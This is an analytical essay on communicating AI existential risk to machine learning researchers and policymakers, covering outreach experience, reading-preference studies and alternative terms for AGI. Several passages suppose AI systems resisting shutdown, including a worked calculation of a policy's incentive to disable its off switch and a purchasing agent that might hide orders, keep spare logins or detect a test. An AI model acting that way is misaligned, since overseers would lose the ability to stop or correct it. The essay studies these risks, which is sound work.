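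Hobbhahn's first claim relies on trend lines, which annoyed some of the experts in Field's later experiment. One compared talk of "OOM-level improvements" (OOM stands for order of magnitude) to Ray Kurzweil's predictions of human-level AI, which the respondent thought rested on counting transistors. Hobbhahn may have had an easier time because he used the graphs only to show that larger models had done better so far. He then asked what might go wrong if this continued for ten years and nobody understood the result, which listeners could consider without believing in a date for AGI.

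### Papers, research topics and less pressure

Hobbhahn found that PhD students and postdocs tended to ignore a blog post but took a paper seriously, even without peer review. He recommended *Concrete problems in AI safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML safety*, both available as preprints. He also recommended *AGI safety from first principles*, although it was posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. According to him, academics trust material their own community has validated. They also have to justify their reading to supervisors and cite it in their own work, which is easier with a paper.

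He also learned to suggest work close to what the listener already did. He suggested that reinforcement learning researchers work on reward design or on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour. He suggested interpretability to people who worked on neural networks. Asking a doctoral student to drop a half-finished thesis for alignment research was unrealistic, since the student needed publications to get the next job and safety work was harder to publish. Listeners cared most about ways to combine safety with an academic career. Mentioning established academics who worked on safety, such as Jacob Steinhardt, helped a little.

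A drawback of this approach was that some people who wanted credit for working on safety redescribed their existing research to fit. Hobbhahn had done this himself, and advised pointing it out politely. Tailoring the request very closely to a listener's current project makes this easy, because a robotics student who learns that robotics is relevant to safety has no reason to change anything.

His behaviour changed most when he stopped trying to convince people. At first he wanted to persuade academics that AI safety mattered and that they should consider working on it, and by that standard nearly every conversation failed. This aim also made him less willing to consider criticism, because he was treating his belief as correct when it was only his best hypothesis. Later he tried to explain why some people work on the problem, admitted where those people had no answers, and let listeners disagree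 even when they gave no good reason. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff set a similar aim for risk communication, which is to inform people's decisions without manipulating them. The new approach also helped him learn from academics, who showed him steps he had skipped and pointed him to literature on robustness and interpretability that he had not known.

He still thought the stakes justified action. The write-up recommends emphasising how much experts disagree, and then allows the speaker to argue that a 10% chance of AI going very badly is enough reason to work on safety full-time. A listener who accepts the 10% may find that reasonable, but one who puts the chance at one in a million will take it as another Pascal's mugging, so the speaker needs to know roughly what the listener believes before making this argument.

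### What the conversations did not change

Postdocs and professors were more dismissive than students. Hobbhahn suggests three possible reasons:

- Their status depends on their current field, so they have a motive to carry on with it.
- He was junior to them.
- They had watched earlier waves of hype collapse, and systems that worked much less well than promised.

Each reason needs a different response. If rank is the problem, a respected colleague might do better than a doctoral student. The memory of failed promises is a substantive objection, and answering it takes evidence about current systems. When a reader asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, Hobbhahn said it depended strongly on whether they thought AI would be transformative soon or was just another hype cycle. His answer supports the third reason, but he had spoken to only a handful of professors and warned against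 generalising.

Many listeners also took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, all of which belong to the field in a broad sense. This misunderstanding was quick to clear up. The belief that AI is a tool that does what people want was harder to change, and it led most listeners to worry more about governments using AI for surveillance than about unintended behaviour. After some discussion, they usually agreed that unintended behaviour was less far-fetched than it had sounded.

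Even academics who accepted that the problem was serious and that they could help rarely changed their research. Hobbhahn nevertheless thought the conversations were worthwhile, because academics who don't switch fields still review papers, influence funding and teach. If he is right, counting career changes misses much of the effect, but nobody recorded whether these academics reviewed safety papers differently afterwards.

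He later reassessed the post when LessWrong, the forum that had published it, reviewed its writing from 2022. By then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and people in civil society, and found them much more receptive. The idea that companies are building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it turned out to be "quite intuitively scary". More people than he expected passed the message on or acted on it, though he put the share at probably less than one in ten. These listeners didn't need a gentle technical introduction. They were also less likely to have a research career at stake, so their reactions are weak evidence of how academics would have responded to the same idea.

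Hobbhahn's advice draws on experience with many people, but he reports impressions and doesn't count who heard which opening. People who stop at a poster offering to answer questions about AI safety are probably more curious than average. He also thought the conversations had become easier over about three years, and his explanations included a better pitch, his higher standing as a PhD student, lower expectations and more capable AI. Any of these could explain some of the apparent success of opening with technical problems.

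### Eight texts and 28 readers

Hobbhahn could change his explanation whenever a listener looked doubtful, which isn't possible with a written text. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) recruited from a random selection of authors who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Roughly 28 people went through all eight texts, some of which were talks with transcripts. They rated each from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

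The table gives each text's rank on each question. A range means that Gates and Burns treated several texts as roughly level.

| Text | Order in which people read it | Liked | Agreed | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (introduction and first three posts) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 7 | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
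| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 2 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 8 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6 | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 5 | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
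| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 4 | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

The rows are in order of overall preference, which combined the three questions. Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith came last, although all three are popular among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good and has long promoted work on AI risk. Gates and Burns concluded that material effective altruists like may not work well for machine learning researchers. They asked for short technical primers, lists of problems researchers could start on immediately, and more published papers.

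Some of these differences are too small to rely on, and Steinhardt's lead over Gates in liking could easily be chance. A reader of the post calculated that Steinhardt's text averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2. If the two texts were equally likeable, a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time. That figure treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people rated both texts. Comparing each person's two ratings would be more sensitive, but if those ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would still be about 14%. Gates considered testing all the ratings together but could not work out how to handle three scores per person for each text, and presented summary statistics instead.

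The fixed order also makes the results harder to interpret. Everyone heard Carlsmith's argument for serious risk right after reading Steinhardt, and it may have seemed worse by comparison. Someone who found that talk too speculative may also have been less patient with Cotra, who came next. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, even though the suggested times add up to three and a half hours, because Gates's talk came seventh and did well. Randomizing the order for each person would have removed most of this problem.

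Participants' written comments were fairly consistent. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they wanted realism and empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fear. These complaints closely match Hobbhahn's experience, though the two projects' findings on Cotra differ. Hobbhahn found that explaining how deep learning could go wrong in as much detail as Cotra or Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, usually worked well. Perhaps the argument works better when a fellow researcher explains it and answers questions. Cotra has also written more than one account of the problem, so Hobbhahn's listeners may have heard a different version.

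### Did readers prefer a milder claim?

The most serious objection to the ranking is that the texts differ in what they claim as well as in how they present it. A commenter on Gates's post noted that Steinhardt discusses AI risk only briefly, mostly in part of the last of his four posts. The main point of the series is that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow, which many machine learning researchers already believed. The commenter added that an article that wasn't about AI risk at all could have won on all three questions.

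Field recounts that Steinhardt also contrasts two styles of thinking about future AI. The engineering style starts from existing systems and their failures, while the philosophical style reasons about the limit of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible today. A researcher could find this contrast fair and useful, and raise Steinhardt's score by giving the text 7 on every question, while remaining certain that AI will never threaten anyone's survival. That researcher would not have accepted the last step of the risk argument, and might not even have considered it.

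The same explanation fits the texts readers agreed with least, those by Cotra and Carlsmith, which another commenter suggested were probably the most direct about existential risk. Some participants who complained of too much focus on existential risk may have been rejecting the conclusion itself, and rewording the argument would not persuade them. Advocates who choose texts by these scores could therefore end up recommending the ones that make the most modest claims.

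Gates's talk is the best evidence against this explanation. About half of what participants watched covered interviews in which researchers responded to the main arguments for AI risk, yet the talk came second overall. So people were willing to spend time on the strong claim when somebody presented it as a finding about their colleagues. But the talk did less well on agreement, where it was level with three others, than on liking and informativeness, as one would expect if people enjoyed learning what their peers thought without necessarily changing their own view. Christiano's talk did poorly on liking even though it was about the different directions of alignment research, so the strength of the claim can't explain the whole ranking.

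Steinhardt's milder text may be more effective than an essay that readers abandon in annoyance, if its readers go on to consider stronger arguments. Hobbhahn followed this order within a single conversation, but Gates and Burns did not check whether anyone read further. One commenter feared that gentler introductions would attract people to topics less relevant to existential risk. That worry is reasonable, since Hobbhahn encountered researchers who relabelled their own projects.

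The ratings may also reflect who wrote each text, since participants saw the authors' names. Steinhardt runs a machine learning group at Berkeley, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, while Carlsmith is a philosopher and Cotra worked as an analyst at a grant-making foundation. A researcher might find an argument thought-provoking from Steinhardt but call the same argument speculative from a philosopher. Standing in machine learning doesn't predict every result, though. Christiano was a respected machine learning researcher and came sixth, while Gates, who was not one, came second. Some participants may have been kinder to Gates because Gates was running the survey.

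Finally, the agreement question did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose one text moves a reader's agreement that AI could escape human control from 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale, and the reader rates their agreement with the text at 3. A second text repeats what the reader already believed and gets a 7. The second text ranks much higher, although only the first changed the reader's view. A commenter suggested asking how much each text shifted views on existential risk, which would have required questioning readers both before and after they read it.

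These details reflect a disagreement about what the exercise was for. One critic thought it "risky" to assume that the arguments were right and only their framing needed work, and wanted to know why knowledgeable researchers rejected them. Gates pointed to the interview results for the researchers' reasons. Another reply was that even if the risk is high, a selfish person could rationally continue AI research. That may be true of some people, but those who had just called the arguments speculative were disputing the risk itself, and more agreeable texts would not answer their objection.

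### Tests since 2025

In Field's randomised experiment, published in 2025, the best-received reading was an excerpt from Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, apparently the same piece that ranked fifth of eight in Gates and Burns. A text's ranking can depend on the other readings tested, so a preference for Russell on one list does not show that researchers would prefer him on another.

Russell's excerpt did not clearly change views more than the other readings did, but this is only weak evidence that how much people like a text is separate from how much it persuades them. With about 22 people per reading, a comparison of two readings had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or more. If the changes in people's answers varied as much as the answers themselves, that is roughly one point on Field's five-point scale. Few advocates would expect the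 effects of two texts to differ that much after five minutes of reading.

No larger randomised test of risk messages on AI researchers appears to have come out since. Kestin and Soares measured views before and after their Harvard event in 2026, but they counted people as "experts" if they described themselves as highly familiar with arguments about AI risk, and did not ask whether they built AI. The views of the 25 people from universities shifted no differently from those of the other 64, but the university group included staff and students from any subject.

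Noah Wilson, who wants to build a public movement for AI safety, tested messages on 100 people in the United States. Each read a short text on one of four topics: expert opinion, literal-minded AI goals and instrumental convergence, Cotra's analogy for superintelligence, or gradual loss of control. Afterwards 79% said they had become more concerned. The text on gradual loss of control raised concern most and the more technical text on goals raised it least, the opposite of what researchers' tastes would suggest, but these differences could be due to chance. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and he asked people to judge how their own views had changed, which encourages them to report a change. The results give little reason to expect researchers to respond the same way.

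### Separating wording, author and content

A better experiment would change one feature of a text at a time. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is a partial model, although it tested the public. It surveyed people before and after they read material about one of two kinds of AI system, written either with or without language that makes AI sound human. It also gave one group articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check that a single reading session could detectably shift opinions. Field's experiment had no such check, so its small shifts could mean that researchers are stubborn or that its readings and questions were too weak to show a change.

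The experimenters could test a milder and a stronger claim about AI risk. The milder one might be that training sometimes gives AI systems goals their developers did not intend, and the stronger one would add that such systems could permanently take control away from people. They would write each claim once in ordinary machine learning vocabulary and once using "AGI", "superintelligence" and "existential risk", then present each text once under a machine learning professor's name and once under a philosopher's. Each researcher would read one of the eight versions, chosen at random.

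If wording is the obstacle, the stronger claim should persuade more people in technical language than in the familiar vocabulary of AI risk. If the claim is the obstacle, it should persuade few people in either. If the author's name matters, two groups who read the same text under different names should respond differently. Gates and Burns could not tell these explanations apart, because the texts they used differed in author, claim and vocabulary.

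The hardest part would be changing the wording without changing the claim. "The system may become difficult to correct" sounds milder than "humanity may lose control", and a writer who meant only to modernise the language could easily weaken the argument. A separate group of researchers should first read the paired versions and estimate how likely and how severe each author thinks the danger is. If their estimates differ between versions, the writers need to revise the texts. Inventing an author would deceive participants, so two real people could approve the same text, and each reader would see one of their names.

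The experimenters should ask about each of the four steps separately, before the reading, right after it and several months later. They could also ask people to restate the argument in their own words, to distinguish those who rejected it from those who misunderstood it. It would still be worth recording how much people liked the reading, because people seldom finish texts they dislike. Offering them a follow-up paper or a small research grant would give some evidence about behaviour, which Hobbhahn found hard to change.

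Detecting an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations for wording, claim or author would take about 350 researchers, again with an 80% chance of success. Finding out whether technical wording helps the stronger claim more than the milder one would take about four times as many, or 1,400, if that difference is also 0.3 standard deviations. Both sample sizes are feasible, since AI Impacts kept 1,580 respondents in its latest survey and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) had about 525 AI researchers in a randomised experiment on a different subject. The 2025 paper asked them to imagine working at a company and coming to believe that its largest model was conscious. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to 2 (supportive), the average answer was 0.52 in the control version and −0.60 in a version without safeguards. That experiment changed the facts of an imaginary case rather than the presentation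 of an argument, so the effects in a test of pitches would probably be much smaller.

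## Stating the risk without the words AGI and superintelligence

To reword the risk argument without changing it, a writer first has to find out what its disputed words mean to the people using them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a way to do this in two February 2008 blog posts, *Taboo Your Words* and *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*. He named it after the party game Taboo, in which a player must get a partner to guess a word like "baseball" without saying "bat", "pitch" or a few other obvious words. Several writers have since tried to describe the danger from AI without "AGI" or "superintelligence", but most replaced one label with another, which Yudkowsky had warned against.

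### How tabooing works

In Yudkowsky's example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. They then agree not to use the word "sound". Albert says the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says nobody hears it. Neither disputes the other's statement, so they never disagreed about the tree.

A shared word can hide a real dispute. Albert and Barry might both call Socrates human, even though Albert expects him to die if he drinks hemlock and Barry expects him to live. Yudkowsky suspected that the term "artificial intelligence" hid disagreement in the same way. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that it was coming within thirty years, but that they would describe quite different events if they couldn't use that term or words like "computers" or "think".

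Suppose two researchers disagree about whether AGI will arrive within ten years. They stop using the term, along with "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "smarter than us", because a synonym would bring back the same confusion. One says she expects software that can do most of the desk work in her company. The other had taken AGI to mean a machine that learns about the world as a child does, but he also expects the software she describes. She then says that people might be unable to switch such software off, and he replies that any engineer could do it. This disagreement doesn't depend on the term, so it is the one they should discuss.

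Yudkowsky's strictest rule is not to invent a new word to replace the old one. He wanted people to describe what they would observe and how the thing works inside. Philosophers have a similar procedure called "unpacking", according to *Rationalist Taboo*, a short reference entry on the technique. The concrete milestones that people proposed in 2026 to replace the term AGI come closer to meeting Yudkowsky's rule than a new name does.

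Descriptions can also be inaccurate or incomplete. Yudkowsky described a baseball bat as a wooden rod, and a reader replied that people often play with an aluminium one. The same reader warned that people tend to shorten such descriptions and drop details that matter. Tabooing a word also requires both people to cooperate. An advocate giving a talk can avoid the disputed words, but has to guess what the audience would have said instead.

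### "Uncontrollable AI"

Karl von Wendt, a German science fiction writer, proposed in 2022 that advocates should talk about "uncontrollable AI" instead of AGI or superintelligence. He was writing for scientists in other fields, politicians and other decision-makers, and had found it frustrating to discuss existential risk with people outside the AI safety community. He had four complaints about the usual terms:

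- They are vague, so two people can understand them very differently, and a vague problem is easy to ignore.
- They make the human mind the yardstick. A listener who thinks machines can never be conscious, or that AGI requires a full understanding of the brain, will conclude that the danger is remote or impossible.
- They remind people of science fiction.
- Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI are committed to building AGI, so they will fight any attempt to restrict it.

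People often complain that AI risk scenarios sound like science fiction. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that argues AI risk is worth taking seriously, also says the "sci-fi" elements in the usual scenarios put people off.

Von Wendt called an AI "uncontrollable" if it can counter most of the measures people take to limit what it can do or to correct its decisions. He pictured a "game of dominance" in which the AI tries to bring about some state of the world and people try to stop it. To win, the AI needs only the skills that beat its opponents in that situation, so it might be superb at manipulating people even if it is hopeless at using tools. It must recognise that it is part of its own plan, but this doesn't require consciousness.

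The new term changes the first step of the risk argument. A listener has to believe only that some AI will become good enough to defeat attempts at control, not that AI will match humans in most intellectual work. Von Wendt thought this might be possible before 2040, but his evidence was a set of expert forecasts about AGI, which gave it a roughly 25% chance of arriving by then. He treated this figure as a probable lower bound because uncontrollable AI might require less capability than AGI. But the bound holds only if AGI would be uncontrollable, so a listener who thinks people could control a human-level system has no reason to accept it.

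Von Wendt expected few developers to object to the claim that "uncontrollable AI would be a bad thing". He was probably right, but agreeing commits them to very little. About a third of the respondents in Field's survey thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and they could accept the claim because they never expect to meet an uncontrollable AI. Von Wendt also suggested banning uncontrollable AI unless somebody could prove it beneficial. A developer would answer that its own system is controllable, and the definition contains no test for this. The phrase works better with an explanation of why a system would resist control. Hobbhahn gave academics such an explanation when he used "uncontrollability" in his pitch.

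Von Wendt received only a few replies, nearly all friendly. One reader thought that software and control engineers, who often find AGI far-fetched, would instinctively dislike anything uncontrollable because they don't want their programs to crash or their factories to become unstable. The same reader worried that talk of superintelligence attracts entrepreneurs, noting that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly praised Nick Bostrom's book before they founded OpenAI. Another preferred "rogue AI" because it was shorter. Nobody reported trying the new phrase on a sceptic, so the replies are evidence only that fellow advocates liked it.

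"Rogue AI" might have been a worse choice. Nielsen (2025) observes in *ASI existential risk* that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that such AI would provide, which includes making dangerous technologies easier to create. Like "rogue AI", "uncontrollable AI" leaves out this danger, because a perfectly obedient system could help somebody build a weapon. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a gradual route in which AI slowly weakens economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. "Uncontrollable AI" excludes this route too, because no single system has to escape anybody's control for it to happen.

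### Presenting AI as unaudited software

In *Reframing the AI Risk* (July 2022), Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI safety, wanted to change more than the name. Ruthenis called the concept of AGI "politically poisonous" because the media had turned it into science fiction and the field's earlier disappointments had made researchers embarrassed to expect it soon. Even those who privately accepted the risk might keep quiet to protect their careers. A better framing would have to survive scrutiny, lead people to reduce the risk, and improve the reputations of those who acted on it.

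Ruthenis suggested avoiding "AGI", "intelligence" and any other word that makes AI sound like an agent, and talking about software instead. Like many large programs, a neural network is too complicated for its makers to understand, contains security holes, and may do what somebody specified rather than what they wanted. Most people would think it mad to put critical infrastructure under the control of a program that nobody had audited or could fix. This is a respectable argument for interpretability research that doesn't depend on a forecast about AGI.

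But Ruthenis admitted that it doesn't cover the experiments AI companies run on unreleased models, and proposed making the argument in stages. Advocates would first get people to accept the comparison with software, then describe "glitches" that spill over into the world, perhaps with language borrowed from nuclear power and pollution. They would wait until later to describe systems that behave like agents.

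One reader replied that talk of "bugs" is dangerously misleading because it implies that developers know what they want and only have to program more carefully, when in fact they train these systems by a process they don't fully understand. This is a strong objection, because the second step of the risk argument depends on that difference. The reader added that the framing would leave the problem to computer security, an underfunded field with other priorities. Another reader predicted that machine learning researchers would conclude from a phrase like "advanced software security" that people worried about AGI were now using euphemisms. The staged plan makes this accusation hard to answer. Hobbhahn also left extinction until late in a conversation, but he discussed it as soon as someone asked.

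To show that framing matters, Ruthenis cited a classic experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. When participants were told that a treatment would save 200 of them, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die. Those two descriptions state the same outcome. But "software nobody has audited" and "a system that resists being switched off" describe different problems, and either can exist without the other, so replacing one phrase with the other changes the claim.

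### Two definitions built for one argument

Other writers kept the claim fixed by defining a new term in detail. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wanted a name for systems that might take power from humanity. He thought they could do so without being AGI or superintelligent, and complained that "AGI" sometimes meant no more than "you know, the big AI thing". His "APS systems" meet three conditions:

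- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Their model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could.

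AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go, counts as a planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model doesn't qualify just because it writes a good business plan on request. It would also have to use plans to pursue its own objectives.

Advanced capability replaces the broad forecast in step one with a narrower one. Planning and strategic awareness support step three, since a system that can't plan, or doesn't understand what power is good for, has no reason to seek it. The definition doesn't depend on whether the objectives are bad, so an APS system can have exactly the goals its makers intended. Carlsmith argues separately for the risks of unintended goals and loss of control. He put the chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070 at 65%, but the chance of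 the whole chain ending in catastrophe at only about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. His first figures imply that, if the first premise is true, the other five have about an 8% chance of all being true. Replacing "AGI" with "APS" hardly helps with someone who has similar doubts, because most of the disagreement is about those five premises.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define "prepotent" AI by its effect on the world. AI is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. Steering the change in another direction doesn't count as stopping it.

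Critch and Krueger avoid "superintelligence" because AI could threaten human survival without most of the abilities the word implies, and because Nick Bostrom's arguments about it seem to assume something like a rational agent. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent in any sense. It only has to copy itself faster than the immune system can respond. They suggest that AI might become prepotent by replicating similarly fast, by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, or by persuading nations to give up their resources.

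Critch and Krueger's definition supports step four, but it also assumes most of that step, because "unstoppable" is one of the conditions. It doesn't use goals or instrumental convergence. They argue that prepotent AI would be dangerous because people need particular temperatures, air, water and food, while machines can already operate on Mars, so most large changes to the Earth would kill us, just as most planets would. A sceptic can answer that developers don't choose their systems at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much care developers take, but they leave open how much would be enough.

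Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" only if humans can't survive it. A future in which people survive without any power would not qualify, although Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. They also exclude extinctions that people could have prevented at any point but didn't. A manager who has seen a company keep selling a harmful product because it made money may find that possibility quite realistic.

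The table applies the three terms to four invented systems.

| System | Uncontrollable AI | APS system | Prepotent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategically aware planner, better than any human at hacking, that obeys its operators | Only if it could defeat them | Yes | Only if nobody could stop its effects on the Earth |
| Software that doesn't plan, but copies itself too fast for anyone to stop and transforms the Earth | Unclear, since von Wendt describes an AI that plans | No | Yes |
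| A planner that evades every shutdown attempt but has little effect on the world | Yes | Only if it is also strategically aware and has skills that bring power | No |
| A harmful, profitable system that people could stop but don't | No | Possibly | No |

### Rewriting "AGI could escape our control"

The sentence "AGI could escape our control" leaves out a lot. "Escape" suggests a machine breaking out of a building, and "our" could mean an engineer or the human race. A fuller version without the disputed words might read, "Developers may build an AI system that can do most intellectual work, that pursues goals they did not intend, and that permanently prevents people from correcting or stopping it." This is long and still abstract, but readers can compare the two rewrites with it.

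For a reinforcement learning researcher, an advocate could say:

> We train a policy on a reward that only approximates what we want, so it may learn some other goal. If the policy plans, and its model of the world includes the people who can interrupt it, then for most goals it has a reason to prevent them from doing so, because it would do worse if interrupted. If it is also better than its operators at finding security holes, the operators may not be able to regain control.

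The researcher can check the reasoning with a small calculation. Suppose the policy gets a return of *R* = 100 for finishing its task and nothing if somebody interrupts it, which happens with probability *p* = 0.1. Disabling the off switch prevents interruption but lowers the return by *c* = 2. Leaving the switch alone gives an average return of (1 − *p*)*R* = 90, and disabling it gives *R* − *c* = 98. Disabling the switch gives a higher average return whenever *pR* is greater than *c*.

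A good researcher will probably object that designers could give the policy a reward of 100 for being interrupted. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 100, and the incentive would disappear. The advocate can reply that this works only if the policy pursues the reward as written, and the worry is that training gave it some other goal. They are now discussing step two, and either could suggest an experiment.

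The rewrite keeps the claims about unintended goals and resistance to correction, and adds a reason for each. It narrows "most intellectual work" to planning and one dangerous skill, and covers only systems trained with rewards. It also omits that the failure could be permanent and could affect everyone, so a researcher might agree with every sentence and picture only a ruined experiment. To restore both points, the advocate could add, "If systems like this ran much of the economy, people might lose control for good."

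A product manager needs a decision more than a mechanism. Suppose the company sells an AI agent that buys supplies for customers:

> In March we plan to let the agent spend $50,000 without approval. Its training rewarded completed orders, so it may try to finish one after we tell it to stop. Before March, I'd like the team to cut off its access in the middle of 50 test orders. If it hides an order or keeps a spare login even once, we delay the launch.

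This version keeps the link between a stand-in measure and unwanted behaviour, and the possibility that the system will resist. It narrows loss of control to one company failing to stop one product, which the manager can do something about. It drops the claim about far more capable systems and any suggestion that the harm could be irreversible. If the agent passes, the manager will reasonably consider the matter closed, even though 50 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6% at 95% confidence, and a more capable agent might recognise that it was in a test.

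An advocate could restore some of what was lost by adding, "We should repeat this with every stronger model, because we may not get a second chance with one that is good enough at hiding what it does." Some company safety policies put this idea in writing by setting capability thresholds above which extra safeguards apply. The manager may still think mainly about the $50,000. An advocate who wants the manager to consider human extinction has to mention it, because nobody could infer it from a test of a purchasing agent.

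### New jargon and missing reasons

A substitute term can be as obscure as the one it replaced. Critch and Krueger had to explain how to pronounce "prepotent", and they noted that its equivalents in several Latin-descended languages mean "arrogant" or "despotic". The word suits their paper, which defines it at length and was written for researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. They also said they weren't trying to show that catastrophe was likely. An advocate who uses "prepotent" in conversation can't assume that listeners have read the definition.

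Familiar words can cause confusion because people often don't ask what they mean. Von Wendt's "uncontrollable" AI could counter "most" human measures in one version of his proposal and "nearly all" of them in another. In *Paths to failure*, a later set of scenarios he helped develop at the AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, it could counter "all human intervention". These claims differ because a system that defeats most safeguards may still be stopped by one of the others.

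Carlsmith's conditions also changed when another paper used them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his first premise to a claim about "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both of these things without knowing what it would gain from power over people. Anyone who adopts one of these terms should occasionally try to make the argument without it.

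Simplification can also remove the reason to believe the claim. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, a conversation template from 2023, is meant mainly for people without a technical background. It opens with the question of why something smarter than us wouldn't become our overlord, and compares us to the species we have accidentally wiped out. Its advice includes not getting drawn into details such as "what do you mean by smarter?" The advice is based on personal experience and was offered with low certainty. Some of it is sensible, including being patient and not pressing people to agree on the spot.

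With a researcher, though, refusing to explain "smarter" would probably end the conversation. The comparison with other species needs defending too. Carlsmith calls a similar argument about chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape many parts of the process that produces AI, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. A listener who thinks of either point has a good reason to reject the short version, and the template doesn't include a reply.

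Carlsmith accepts that one could describe AI systems causing a catastrophe without mentioning agency or objectives. But he thinks the best explanation of why anyone should expect such a catastrophe is still that systems which plan towards objectives have reasons to seek power. This counts against Ruthenis's plan to drop every word that suggests an agent. An advocate with two minutes can leave out AGI and the date it might arrive, but should still explain why a system would resist being switched off.

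## Why AGI stopped working as a shared term

For about twenty years, advocates could say "AGI" to researchers without defining it. Every common definition described something far beyond existing software, so it hardly mattered which one a listener had in mind. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that this no longer works. The best AI systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. One person can say AGI has arrived and another that it is ten years away, and both may be describing the same software accurately.

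### How the definitions came apart

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, "general" distinguished a much more capable kind of AI from narrow programs such as spam filters, and people could understand the term without agreeing on the details. Today's systems fit some of these ideas but not others, so the differences between them now matter.

Each definition of AGI depends on a different mix of tasks, and AI systems are "jagged", meaning that they beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. If AI had improved evenly, from a preschooler's level to a graduate's in every respect, a system would have met most of the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would have mattered less.

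People disagreed about whether Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was AGI. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that it basically was, or at least that it met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra rejected that claim in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, pointing out that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a profitable vending machine and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thought it also failed Wikipedia's definition, which requires AI to equal or beat people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same observations lead to different conclusions under other definitions that Toner discusses.

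| Definition of AGI | What decides it | Did Claude Opus 4.5 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The original contrast with "narrow" AI | Whether it can do many kinds of task | Yes. Toner thinks even the first ChatGPT was "general" in this sense |
| OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | How much paid work it does better than people, and with how little help | Ball says yes, Cotra says no |
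| François Chollet, an AI researcher: a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | How well it learns | Probably not |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have | Whether any human ability is missing | No |

Ball and Cotra could agree on every test result for Opus 4.5 and still disagree about whether it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, because "most economically valuable work" is ambiguous. The phrase could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and it could include nursing and bricklaying or only desk work.

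The meaning of human-level AI has also shifted. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". Machines turned out to be bad at handling objects, and according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. Eventually the term came to mean doing what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet, though a roboticist may still take it to include physical tasks.

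Some researchers also associate the term AGI with an old insult to their work. Joanna Bryson, a technology ethicist who worked in AI when the term spread, thinks it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on narrow problems. An advocate who opens with AGI may revive that dispute with someone who has spent a career on computer vision.

### How wording changes forecasts

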